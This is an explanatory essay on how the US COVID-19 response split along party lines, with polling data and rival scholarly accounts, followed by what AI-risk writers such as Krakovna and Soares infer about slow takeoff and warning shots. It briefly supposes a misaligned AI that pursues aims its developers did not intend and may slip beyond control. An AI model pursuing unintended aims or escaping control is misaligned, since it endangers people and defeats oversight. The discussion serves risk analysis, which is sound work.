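# Partisan division over COVID-19 and what it suggests about coordinating against an AI threat

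## How the COVID-19 response became a party matter in the United States

COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020 and had killed a million people there by May 2022, according to the pandemic timeline of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Governments fought it with closures, mask rules and later vaccines. For a few weeks most Democrats and most Republicans backed the early restrictions, but within a year they disagreed about many of them, and the disagreement lasted. *5 Years Later*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025), found that 72% of American adults thought the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together.

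A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between supporters of two parties in a belief, behaviour or outcome. If 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans wear masks, the gap is 30 points. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party among its supporters. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Two people can agree on every mask rule and still dislike each other for supporting different parties.

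Americans were more divided by party over COVID-19 than over earlier outbreaks. *COVID-19 Revealed Record-High Political Divides in Public Health* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025) reports on a study that pooled 170 opinion polls about outbreaks since the 1950s. Before 2020, Democrats were about 5 points more likely than Republicans to call themselves very concerned about infection, but during COVID-19 the gap was nearly 25 points. The gap in unwillingness to take a vaccine grew from under 2 points to nearly 24. The study could not adjust for the size of each outbreak, so some of the increase may reflect how much more COVID-19 disrupted people's lives than Ebola or the 2001 anthrax letters did.

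Writers concerned about advanced AI study the episode because they expect a similar problem. The virus threatened everyone, but scientists took months to work out how it spread. It killed the old far more often than the young, and slowing it meant closing businesses and schools. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could also endanger people of every party. Experts might dispute the size of the danger, and the cost of precautions might fall on particular firms and workers. How far the comparison holds is disputed.

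### Who decided what

No single office ran the American response. The president and the secretary of health could declare emergencies, restrict entry to the country and spend the money Congress gave them. The CDC mostly issued advice on masks, distancing and isolation periods, which states and individuals did not have to follow. Its binding orders were narrower, such as quarantine for 195 citizens flown home from Wuhan, a halt to cruises and, in 2021, a mask requirement on public transport. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests, drugs and vaccines Americans could use, often through an emergency use authorization, which it can grant faster than full approval. A committee that advises the CDC then recommended who should get each vaccine.

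Governors held the powers that most affected daily life. Under state emergency laws, they ordered residents to stay at home, closed businesses and required masks, though legislatures and courts could challenge these orders. School boards, most of them locally elected, usually decided when schools reopened and whether students had to wear masks, unless the state overrode them.

Governors and school boards mostly ordered non-pharmaceutical measures, which are steps against infection other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools. *Timing of Community Mitigation and Changes in Reported COVID-19 and Community Mobility* (2020), a CDC study of four metropolitan areas, also lists bans on large gatherings, restrictions on businesses and stay-at-home orders.

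Because authority lay with the states, policy could follow each state's politics. Brookings' *Politics is wrecking America's pandemic response* combined Gallup surveys of just under 50,000 adults, taken from March to August 2020, with records of state policy. People in states that Hillary Clinton had won in 2016 were far more likely to live under mask mandates, stay-at-home orders or limits on gatherings than people in states that Donald Trump had won. The paper adjusted for how hard the disease had hit each place, and the difference remained. A Democrat in California and a Republican in Nebraska therefore differed in the rules they lived under as well as in their opinions, and a gap in behaviour between the parties in national polls reflects both.

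### From agreement to protest

The CDC reported the first American case on 20 January 2020, and the secretary of health, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency on 31 January. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. Two days later New York City closed its schools to 1.1 million pupils, and Ohio, under a Republican governor, told restaurants and bars to close. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the whole state to stay at home on 19 March.

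In a survey of 19–24 March 2020, described in Pew Research Center's *5 facts about partisan reactions to COVID-19 in the U.S.*, 94% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans thought it necessary to close schools. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate public-health officials' work excellent or good (84% against 74%).

The parties' agreement was limited to measures, and it was incomplete. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 81% of Democrats but only 61% of Republicans favoured requiring most businesses to close. The parties had differed on the danger itself from the start. Bloomberg (2020) reported a Pew survey of 10–16 March in which 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the population's health. A week later the shares were 78% and 52%. Both had risen by 19 points, leaving the gap at 26 points.

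Closures became a partisan issue in April, when people began arguing about how soon to lift them. In a Pew poll of 7–12 April, reported in The Hill's *Two-thirds of Americans worry states will lift restrictions on public activity*, 81% of Democrats worried more that their state would reopen too quickly than that it would reopen too slowly, while Republicans split 51% to 48%. By early May the Democratic share had reached 87% and Republicans were still evenly divided, according to TechNewsLit.

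The street protests began in the same weeks. On 15 April thousands of people in cars jammed the roads around Michigan's Capitol in Lansing to oppose the stay-at-home order of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat. *Trump backers protest Michigan stay-at-home orders at state capitol* (Herald, 2020) identified the organiser as the Michigan Conservative Coalition, a Republican-aligned group, and noted that Whitmer's rules were among the strictest in the country and Michigan's infections among the fastest-growing. Two weeks later hundreds returned to the Capitol, and the state House passed a resolution to sue the governor (*Protesters show up at state Capitol*, Michigan Public, 2020).

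On 17 April, Trump called on Twitter to "liberate" Virginia, Minnesota and Michigan, all of which had Democratic governors (Torres, 2020, *Trump tweets to 'liberate' some states*). The tweets are an example of a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders or media indicating to supporters which position their side holds. They conflicted with a plan his own administration had published the day before, which asked states to meet benchmarks, such as a fall in cases, before they reopened. Anti-lockdown protests were already increasing rapidly before the tweets and surged afterwards, according to the news-event data in the United States Studies Centre's *Coronavirus anti-lockdown movement surges in the US after Donald Trump's LIBERATE tweet*.

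Most stay-at-home orders did not last long. Alaska was the first state to end its order, on 24 April. By 31 May, according to a CDC study summarised in CIDRAP's *COVID-19 Scan for Sep 03, 2020* (2020), 22 states and territories had turned their orders into advice, 11 had ended them or let them expire, and one state's orders had been struck down by its supreme court. Only eight jurisdictions kept a mandatory order for at least part of their population beyond that date. Disputes over schools, restaurants and gatherings went on much longer.

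### Masks

Officials first urged the public not to buy masks in bulk, because hospitals were short of them. On 3 April 2020, the CDC instead recommended that everyone wear one outside the home. People of both parties responded quickly. Data for Progress' *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing* found that fewer than one in four Americans wore masks in late March, but 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans did by the end of April.

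That 10-point gap soon widened, at least by a strict measure of mask-wearing. Axios' *The U.S. divide on coronavirus masks* (2020) reported that 49% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans wore a mask every time they left home between 10 April and 4 May, rising to 65% and 35% between 8 May and 22 June. Using a looser measure, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say they regularly wore a mask in stores* (2020) reported that 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wore a mask in shops all or most of the time in early June, a gap of 23 points.

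By then politicians had taken positions on masks. Trump had not appeared in public in one, and he told Axios that people at his June rally in Tulsa should "do what they want". California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, made masks compulsory that month, while Nebraska's Republican governor refused to. Local custom mattered as well as party. Republicans in Democratic-leaning states wore masks more often than Republicans elsewhere, though less often than their Democratic neighbours.

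### The election and the vaccines

During the 2020 campaign, the federal government's dealings with health agencies became part of the partisan dispute. Trump stopped American funding for the World Health Organization (WHO) in April and began withdrawing the United States from it in July. That same month, his administration told hospitals to send key data to a new system at the federal health department instead of to the CDC.

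In the last weeks before the 2020 election, Trump presented lockdowns as tyranny. On 1 November he told voters that they were choosing between deadly lockdowns under Joe Biden and a quick end to the crisis through a safe vaccine. *Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yang, Imouza et al., 2024) tracked how differently left-leaning and right-leaning Twitter users wrote about the same public health measures from October 2020 to early January 2021. Some of the sharpest peaks in this difference, for both lockdowns and masks, fell on days when a Trump tweet spread widely. Another came when President-elect Biden proposed mask mandates. The peaks mostly lasted only a few days. Difference in wording is a rough measure of division, and the study had no direct evidence that the events caused the peaks.

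Trump had promised vaccines and his administration had paid to develop them, so they did not begin as a Democratic cause. Willingness to take one fell by nearly 20 points in both parties between May and September 2020, according to The Hill's *Fewer Americans say they would take a COVID-19 vaccine*. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) found that 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were willing in September. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

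Biden took office on 20 January 2021. In February, the Pew Research Center asked again about vaccines and the measures of the previous spring. *Growing Share of Americans Say They Plan To Get a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) reports most of the answers. The table shows them beside answers from earlier Pew surveys, with Democrats first in each pair. The February vaccine figures include people who had already had a dose.

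| Belief or behaviour | Earlier survey | Gap (points) | 16–21 February 2021 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak is a major threat to public health | 59% v. 33% (March 2020) | 26 | 82% v. 41% | 41 |
| Closing schools is necessary | 94% v. 85% (March 2020) | 9 | 66% v. 25% | 41 |
| Wears a mask in shops all or most of the time | 76% v. 53% (June 2020) | 23 | 90% v. 83% | 7 |
| Would take a vaccine | 58% v. 44% (September 2020) | 14 | 83% v. 56% | 27 |

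Closures divided the parties most. *SEAN COVID-19 Survey Summary* (Langer Research Associates, 2021) reports that the partisan gap on limiting restaurants to carry-out grew from 13 points to 51 in under a year. Support for closing schools fell among Democrats and fell much further among Republicans. The gap in mask-wearing narrowed. By February 2021, 35 states and the District of Columbia required masks in indoor public places, and most Republicans wore them, though they were less supportive of the rules. *Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs* (Rabb, Nadgir and colleagues, 2024) cites a Pew survey that found a 24-point gap on whether masks were necessary on planes and public transport. Willingness to be vaccinated had risen among Republicans since September, but it had risen twice as much among Democrats.

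### The mandates of 2021 and the end of the emergency

Supply was the first obstacle to vaccination. By the end of 2020 only 2.8 million Americans had received a dose, against a federal goal of 20 million. Deliveries then sped up, reaching 100 million doses by mid-March and 200 million by 21 April, and the administration told states to open vaccination to every adult by 1 May. In March the CDC began to relax its mask advice for vaccinated people. The more contagious Delta variant became dominant in June, and on 27 July the agency again asked everyone in areas of high transmission, vaccinated or not, to wear a mask indoors.

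On 9 September 2021 Biden moved from urging vaccination to requiring it for many workers. He announced that employers with 100 or more workers would have to require vaccination or weekly tests, and that staff at health facilities receiving Medicare or Medicaid money would have to be vaccinated. Republican state officials sued, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers but let the one for health workers stand. Meanwhile, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had forbidden any employer in his state to compel vaccination. He and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, both Republicans, also barred school districts from requiring masks, though several districts defied them. Republican governors were now overruling local boards and private firms, whereas in 2020 Republicans had defended local choice against governors' orders.

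By January 2022, 90% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans had taken a vaccine, according to polling that Rabb and colleagues cite. This 26-point gap was about as wide as the gap in intentions to get vaccinated a year earlier.

The remaining rules ended within months. In March 2022 Hawaii became the last state to announce an end to its general indoor mask mandate, and in April a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask order for public transport. The federal public health emergency that Azar had declared in January 2020 ended on 11 May 2023. Official death counts depend on testing and on what doctors write on death certificates, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier years. The WHO used this method to estimate the pandemic's worldwide toll for 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million, whereas governments had confirmed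 only 6 million deaths by March 2022.

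## Two explanations of why the response divided

Scholars mostly blame one of two groups for the division. Political scientists and psychologists such as Shana Gadarian and Jay Van Bavel blame party leaders, above all President Trump, and the party loyalties that led people to follow them. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, put more of the blame on the experts and officials behind the closures. Macedo and Lee accept that party shaped both opinion and state policy, and several of their critics accept that health officials made serious mistakes. The two sides disagree about which did more to divide the country.

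### Leaders and party loyalty

Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky set out the first explanation at length in *Pandemic Politics* (2022). They start from the premise that health is not inherently partisan, which recent history supports. In *Reflections and Revisionism*, the public-health law scholar Parmet (2026) points out that George W. Bush's administration drew up pandemic plans that included non-pharmaceutical measures, and that Republican leaders attacked President Obama in 2014 for using such measures too timidly against Ebola.

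On this account, COVID-19 became partisan because Trump, who was running for re-election, tied the pandemic to his political fortunes and chose to play down the danger. His supporters then judged precautions by what they meant for their side, and Democrats took the crisis as proof that he did not care about the public's welfare.

On this account, people took their view of the disease from politicians because few could judge an unfamiliar virus for themselves, and in February 2020 it did not yet seem an urgent threat to most Americans. People tend to rely on party cues when an issue seems remote, and *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* notes that political leaders had split over the virus well before the national emergency of 13 March. Once people had taken a view, they may have interpreted later news to fit it, even when the virus was killing people nearby.

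*The Costs of Polarizing a Pandemic* (Van Bavel et al., 2024) traces the division through judgments of risk, distancing, masks and vaccination, and concludes that the American death toll was largely preventable and that polarization was a large part of the cause. *Political Polarization Harms Public Health* (Gadarian, Van Bavel et al., 2024) adds that the partisan gaps in behaviour grew even as evidence of the danger accumulated. If Republicans had merely lacked information, the gaps should have shrunk. The gap in mask-wearing shrank by early 2021, but by then most states required masks.

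The timing favours this account over one that begins with government overreach. Pew found a wide partisan gap in concern about the virus by mid-March 2020, before any state had issued a statewide stay-at-home order. Some later events fit less well, because several Republican governors did not simply follow Trump's lead. They reopened their states faster than the White House advised, and in April Trump publicly disagreed with Georgia's governor about it.

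A gap between the parties also does not by itself show that polarization caused it, since Republicans and Democrats differ in where they live and what work they do. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues, 2025) screened 2,021 articles for studies that measured polarization itself, either as affective polarization or as the distance between people's political views. Only nine qualified, and all were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people or places without following them over time. They therefore could not show whether polarization came before the health behaviour.

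Four of the nine studies linked greater political polarization to less vaccination or less willingness to be vaccinated. In a 2021 American survey of 1,427 people, Republicans' odds of intending to take a vaccine were about 0.6 times Democrats' among respondents who perceived little polarization, and 0.1 times among those who perceived a lot. Results for affective polarization were mixed. In a study of 24 states, people from the party opposed to their governor reported slightly more precautions if they were affectively polarized than if they were not. The only study that examined deaths, across 165 European regions, found no clear link with polarization.

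These nine studies are too weak to support the conclusion that polarization caused a large share of American deaths. But Ipekci and colleagues excluded 31 papers for measuring party identity rather than polarization, and much of the evidence for the partisan explanation comes from papers like those.

### Why leaders might escape blame

Elected leaders usually have a selfish reason to keep people alive, because voters may remove them if they fail. Beramendi and Rodden (2022) argue in *Polarization and Accountability in Covid Times* that polarization weakens this incentive. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is v − ad², where v is how competent she thinks the candidate is, d is the ideological distance she perceives between them, and a > 0 is how much ideology matters to her.

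Suppose the two parties are at −z and z on a left-right line, and every voter shares the exact position of one party. Each voter is then 2z away from the other party, and she will vote for its candidate only if that candidate seems more competent than her own party's by more than 4az². If both parties were twice as far from the centre, the rival would need a lead four times as large. A voter at the midpoint is equally far from both parties, so she chooses on competence alone. A polarized country has few such voters, and an incumbent there can preside over many deaths without losing many votes.

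Because the distances are a matter of perception, a party can widen them by publicising its rival's least popular positions, even if no voter's opinions change. Voters may also define competence differently, with some judging a governor by deaths and others by jobs.

The model applies to leaders of either party, but Beramendi and Rodden think the pandemic put the right in a harder position. The first measures were closures, new regulations and very large public spending. Left-wing parties could present these as an extension of what they already wanted. A right-wing leader who adopted them risked appearing to have moved left, and so had more to gain from scepticism. Once scepticism about closures had proved popular with core supporters, it made sense to extend it to masks and vaccines. Beramendi and Rodden think the positions might have been reversed, since right-wing parties often favour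 using state power to enforce law and order, and left-wing parties often defend civil liberties.

American conditions made it even easier to avoid blame. Most deaths in the first wave were in Democratic cities, where few people would have voted for a Republican anyway. Since the federal government and the states shared authority, each could blame the other. Democrats faced political temptations too. In 2021, when they held the White House, its press secretary promoted their relief package to supporters as among the most progressive laws in American history, although its stated purpose was to deal with the pandemic.

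County results from the 2020 election are consistent with this argument. In the 100 counties with the highest death rates by election day, Trump's support was on average four points higher than in 2016. His largest losses came in educated suburbs where comparatively few people had died. But these figures are not adjusted for other differences between counties. Beramendi and Rodden acknowledge that Baccini and colleagues, who adjusted for many of these differences, found that local deaths reduced Trump's vote. Warshaw, Vavreck and Baxter-King found that survey respondents in places with rising deaths approved of Trump less. Voters may therefore have punished failure to some extent, which would give leaders more reason to prevent deaths than the simplest version of the model implies.

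Beramendi and Rodden also compared countries and found somewhat more excess deaths where voters saw rival parties as further away. They treat this as preliminary and warn that, for one of their measures, deaths may have affected partisan division rather than the reverse. People of all parties can easily agree that a government did well when few have died, as in Australia.

### The case against experts and governments

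Macedo and Lee wrote *In Covid's Wake* (2025) largely for academics, journalists and officials on their own political side. Macedo calls himself a Democrat and fairly progressive. They argue that experts knew before 2020 how weak the evidence for closures was, and that governments closed schools and businesses anyway without weighing the harm. The people who designed and defended these policies could mostly work from home. Macedo and Lee contrast this "laptop class", as they call it, with the shop workers, tradespeople and poorer families whom the policies hurt more. When other scientists objected, leading experts treated them as dangerous rather than mistaken.

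On this view, much of the public's distrust was a response to real failures. Macedo and Lee accept that Republicans and Democrats saw the pandemic differently, but they think educated progressives had also adopted a partisan mindset and so stopped taking seriously any argument they associated with the other side.

Much depends on whether the measures saved lives. Lee compared the fifty states and found that, before vaccines arrived, those with stricter rules did not have lower death rates. Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025) summarised the book as finding no evidence that the measures reduced deaths. Lee was more cautious in an interview, Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), saying that the evidence neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. Other researchers dispute her finding about death rates.

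Parmet objects more generally that Macedo and Lee blame people who did not hold power. Most of the governors who set the rules in 2020 were Republicans. Macedo and Lee show that governors' decisions followed party but do not ask why Republicans came to reject measures that a Republican White House had at first supported. They also say little about conservative politicians and media. Parmet suggests, but does not test, that progressives may have supported long closures partly because conservative media were discouraging milder precautions such as masks. If so, the experts' rigidity was partly a result of the division rather than its cause.

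Parmet has a personal stake in the argument because she helped write a letter that Macedo and Lee criticise. Another critic, the biologist Joshua Weitz, has one too, because he studied the virus's spread from January 2020 and helped run a mass-testing programme at Georgia Tech. In *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, a dialogue with his colleague Greg Gibson, Weitz complains that Macedo and Lee ignore the misinformation and ineffective cures that Trump and Republican governors promoted.

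### Doubts from before the pandemic

In 2019 the WHO reviewed the evidence for measures governments might use against a respiratory pandemic and rated most of it weak. It advised against four of the best-known measures in any circumstances: contact tracing, quarantine of people exposed to infection, screening of travellers and border closures. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described a seminar by Macedo and Lee on the subject. According to Macedo, earlier pandemic plans also predicted that leaders would be tempted to impose such measures to show they were in charge, and urged officials to be frank with the public about the certain costs and uncertain benefits.

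Some experts had gone further. According to a review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson and others had thought such measures were not worthwhile, mainly because they would damage health, livelihoods and children's development.

Macedo and Lee think China's example changed experts' minds. A WHO mission spent about a week in China and endorsed the Chinese strategy for the whole world in a February 2020 report. Italy soon imposed a lockdown, and other countries followed. Macedo thinks the mission should never have taken the Chinese authorities' claims on trust.

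Public-health researchers reply that Macedo and Lee conflate different kinds of measure. Parmet had criticised pandemic plans in 2008, and in March 2020 she helped write an open letter that hundreds of scholars signed. She says that she and other critics of quarantine objected to confining particular people or groups, because officials had often used such powers against immigrants, sex workers and the sick. She says they did not object to rules that applied to everyone, such as limits on gatherings. She adds that the United States never adopted China's far more sweeping restrictions.

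Her distinction defends the letter's signatories against the charge of hypocrisy. It is a weaker answer to the WHO's report, which gave a low rating to the evidence for school closures as well as quarantine. But the low rating doesn't show that these measures fail, and the report dealt with influenza. It kept school closures and public mask-wearing as options for a severe pandemic.

COVID-19 also differed from influenza in ways that made waiting for better evidence more dangerous. Many people spread it without knowing they were infected. Weitz and other scientists estimated in early 2020 that each case would lead to about three more if nobody took precautions, and that about one infection in a hundred would be fatal. An epidemic of that kind could infect 80% of the population, which in the United States would have meant more than two million deaths. These estimates were a reason to act quickly,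 but governors could not learn from them which measures would work or how long to keep them.

### The costs of closures

Macedo and Lee accuse officials of counting the lives that closures might save and little else. The harms they list include lost education, business failures, unemployment, loneliness and greater inequality. Federal relief alone cost more than $5 trillion, according to the part of their introduction that Floyd (2025) reprints in *Professors Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee Assess the Politics of Covid*. They also cite Francis Collins, who in 2020 directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Collins later said that people with a public-health mindset attach "infinite value" to saving a life and none to whether a policy disrupts people's lives or ruins the economy.

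Lee sees the same narrowness in articles in which journalists asked epidemiologists whether they would attend a sports event or a religious service. She told Undark that specialists in infection were bound to give it unusual weight, and that people who could comfortably stay at home were poor judges of the hardship. Her interviewer suggested that epidemiologists might understand the consequences of infection better. Lee agreed but said that their expertise could not settle the trade-offs.

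Parmet answers that many experts did consider the harm that mandatory measures could do. The March 2020 letter said that governments imposing them must protect people from job loss and economic hardship. She and her colleagues then edited two volumes of policy advice by more than fifty experts, which included recommendations on low-wage workers and racial minorities. Congress extended unemployment benefits, guaranteed paid leave, made it easier to get Medicaid and food assistance, and temporarily halted evictions. Parmet in turn accuses Macedo and Lee of giving an incomplete account of the harm from COVID-19, because they say little about children who lost parents, treat long-lasting symptoms too lightly and overlook the danger to prisoners and people with weak immune systems.

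She also finds their advice inconsistent. Macedo and Lee tell experts to stay within their field, yet they criticise epidemiologists for concentrating on infections and deaths. If experts should stay within their field, elected officials should have weighed those harms against other concerns.

The policy volumes show that scholars discussed the harms of closures, and the relief laws show that Congress paid to offset some of them. Neither source shows that governors weighed those harms against the benefits before ordering or extending closures. Parmet concedes that decision-makers often undervalued schoolchildren's interests, and Gibson, in his dialogue with Weitz, counts the failure to balance social and economic harms among the main mistakes of the response.

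### Dissent and the Great Barrington Declaration

According to Macedo, experts reached a consensus in about April 2020 and then treated disagreement as a breach of wartime unity. In March the physician David Katz, one of the prominent dissenters, had warned in *The New York Times* that closing schools and businesses might do more harm than the virus.

The best-known dissent, *The Great Barrington Declaration*, came in October. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, who worked at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, argued that lockdowns were doing devastating damage to public health, including fewer childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings and worse outcomes for heart disease. They recommended "focused protection", meaning strong measures to shield the old and the sick while healthy people went back to normal life. As the virus spread among people at low risk, they argued, the population would approach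 herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak can no longer grow.

BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public-health scientists had signed the Great Barrington Declaration within days. Members of the public could also sign, and an August 2023 printout of its website, *Great Barrington Declaration* (2023), shows about 937,000 signatures.

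Four days after the Declaration appeared online, Collins emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert. He called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. Magness (2026), in *Remembering and Rebuking the Covid Regime*, recounts how he and a colleague obtained the emails while working for the American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian organisation that had hosted the meeting that produced the Declaration. Peterson (2025), who reviewed Macedo and Lee's book favourably, goes further, saying that Collins and Fauci persuaded news outlets and social media companies to ignore the Declaration's authors.

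Macedo and Lee also describe federal officials pressing social media companies to remove or hide posts by scientists and others whom the officials accused of spreading misinformation. They cite a federal judge who in 2023 called this the largest campaign of government censorship in American history. The Supreme Court overturned his injunction in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether officials had censored anyone. In the separate dispute over the origin of the virus, Macedo and Lee make a similar complaint about the treatment of scientists who suspected that it came from a laboratory.

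Public-health researchers thought focused protection could not work. Parmet cites an estimate that more than 176 million Americans had at least one condition that put them at high risk, and says the Declaration did not explain how to separate them from everyone else. Young people who spread the virus without symptoms would still meet older relatives and colleagues. Herd immunity was further off than the Declaration suggested, since COVID-19 kept killing people long after most restrictions had ended. Macedo and Lee concede that some of the Declaration's drafters had earlier underestimated how deadly the disease was and how long it would last. Weitz adds that vaccines were only months away, so people who avoided infection in late 2020 could have some protection by the time they encountered the virus.

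Parmet also doubts that the dissenters lost, because by the summer of 2020 most governors were closer to the Declaration's position than to its opponents'. Peterson, on the other side of the debate, makes nearly the same point, that the Declaration matched existing practice in Sweden and in Republican parts of the United States. Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Declaration, has directed the NIH since April 2025, with the support of Macedo and Lee.

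The critics concede more about how officials behaved. Parmet is troubled by Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate and by some official attempts to limit dissent online, although she notes that governments have long regulated misleading professional and commercial speech. The emails support a narrower charge than Peterson's. Even if the proposal was unsound, its authors could still deserve a fair hearing. Scientists often ask colleagues to rebut a proposal they think dangerous, but Collins ran the agency that many of those colleagues depended on for funding.

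But the emails cannot explain the original division, because they became public in December 2021, more than a year after the parties had split over closures. At most, they confirmed suspicions that many people already held.

### Masks, schools and protests

Macedo and Lee ask whether officials told "noble lies", untruths they thought would serve the public. The usual example is the early advice against masks, which Fauci and the surgeon general gave before the CDC changed course. Parmet agrees that the early statements were errors. Weitz criticizes the CDC and the WHO more broadly for demanding overwhelming proof before abandoning mistaken assumptions about how the virus travelled through the air. The agencies kept telling people to stay six feet apart, although infected breath could linger in a room and drift much further.

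The critics disagree with Macedo and Lee about what follows from this. Macedo and Lee say researchers have not shown that mask mandates significantly reduce the spread of respiratory viruses. Weitz distinguishes masks from mandates, since a good mask can filter out most virus particles, but a mandate fails because people ignore it or wear poor masks. Parmet sees masks as a milder alternative to closures. The reversal may have damaged trust later, but it did not immediately split the parties, since most Democrats and most Republicans were wearing masks within weeks.

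Advice on schools changed more than once. Before the pandemic, many experts doubted the value of closing schools pre-emptively. In March 2020 almost every school closed, with support from both parties. In late June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to aim to bring pupils back to classrooms. Trump then demanded that schools reopen and threatened to cut funding for those that did not, and within days the academy joined the main teachers' unions in a more guarded statement. This episode fits either explanation, because an expert body changed its emphasis under political pressure, and Trump's demand probably created much of that pressure.

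Macedo and Lee blame long school closures on progressive politics and point out that states which kept schools shut did no better against COVID-19. Parmet replies that many public-health experts objected when states reopened bars and restaurants before schools. She takes this as a sign that the hospitality industry had as much influence as the experts or the unions.

Critics' simplest accusation of double standards concerned the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. More than 1,000 health professionals and others signed an open letter supporting the protests, arguing that racism was itself a threat to public health. They asked protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, but said their support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders. At the time, many Americans could not hold a normal funeral or attend a religious service.

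Defenders of the letter could point to the low risk of infection outdoors. The economist Dhaval Dave and his colleagues compared cities with and without large protests and found no evidence that the protests had caused new growth in cases. That finding addresses whether the gatherings were dangerous but not the complaint about fairness, because the signatories distinguished between protests by their purpose as well as their risk. Parmet's review does not cover the protests.

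Macedo made the same complaint to Undark about worship, saying officials had restricted a fundamental liberty without weighing it fairly. Parmet cites a case from Nevada, which let casinos reopen on easier terms than churches, as evidence of the power of business. Her example suggests that what opened did not depend only on the priorities of public-health experts. But the decision might look equally arbitrary to a churchgoer, whoever was responsible for it.

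### Four questions that could decide between them

The two accounts differ on several matters of fact:

- **Did party cues change behaviour?** The partisan explanation requires that people distanced or wore masks partly because of what their leaders said, over and above the effects of local infections, jobs and rules.
- **Did the measures work?** If closures saved few lives for their cost, opposition to them was more reasonable than the partisan explanation implies. If they saved many, Macedo and Lee's case is weaker, although officials could still have been wrong to silence dissent.
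- **Did deaths follow party?** Van Bavel and colleagues' conclusion needs Republicans to have died at higher rates because of their choices, and not only because they were older or lived further from good hospitals.
- **Did other countries divide too?** Experts recommended closures in much of the world. If most countries avoided a comparable partisan gap, such advice cannot be a sufficient explanation for the American one.

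## What writers on AI risk infer from the pandemic

Researchers who worry about advanced AI began drawing lessons from COVID-19 within months of the first lockdowns. Most wrote about government competence, and few said much about partisan division. Some concluded that societies ignore a danger until it is too late to prevent, while others concluded that people react with surprising force once they can see it. Critics of AI regulation have since argued that the pandemic shows frightened people overreact.

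### A rehearsal for slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made one of the earliest comparisons in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI progresses gradually enough for society to see problems and respond before systems are beyond control. Krakovna uses researcher Paul Christiano's more exact definition, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

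Her argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a sudden one only if society uses the extra time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious.
2. COVID-19 gave governments the same three opportunities.
3. Most governments wasted them.
4. The institutions that would deal with advanced AI are no more competent, unless they improve first.

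She concludes that a slow takeoff would probably not go well by default and might be little safer than a sudden one.

Governments did not adapt what they had learned from SARS in 2003 to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use that time to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted early action risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects people who warn about AI to face the same problem, because sceptics can keep dismissing each new advance as not real AI.

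She called the post fairly speculative and later added evidence on both sides in a comment. Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, so they may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

Some readers thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, since an unknown virus spread around the world in weeks. Most governments acted within about two months, which was slow for an epidemic but would be quick for a problem that takes years to develop. Krakovna's stronger evidence is therefore that most governments did not stock up on medical supplies before 2020, even though experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years. That failure is harder to excuse, because stockpiling was cheap and there was plenty of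 time.

### Why a warning shot might change little

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that could alert society to a larger danger of the same kind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that such an event would probably not make governments act sensibly on AI. His main example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or deadly in order to study it.

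1. COVID-19 was a warning shot about dangerous viruses, which cost millions of lives and trillions of dollars.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research afterwards should have been easy, because governments often pay for it and few people profit from it.
3. Governments did almost nothing to restrict it.
4. Restricting AI would be much harder, because companies expect enormous profits from it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

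If governments failed the easier test, Soares reasons, nobody should count on them to pass the harder one.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a remote chance that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since they had brought so little benefit. This argument does not require a laboratory origin, which remains disputed.

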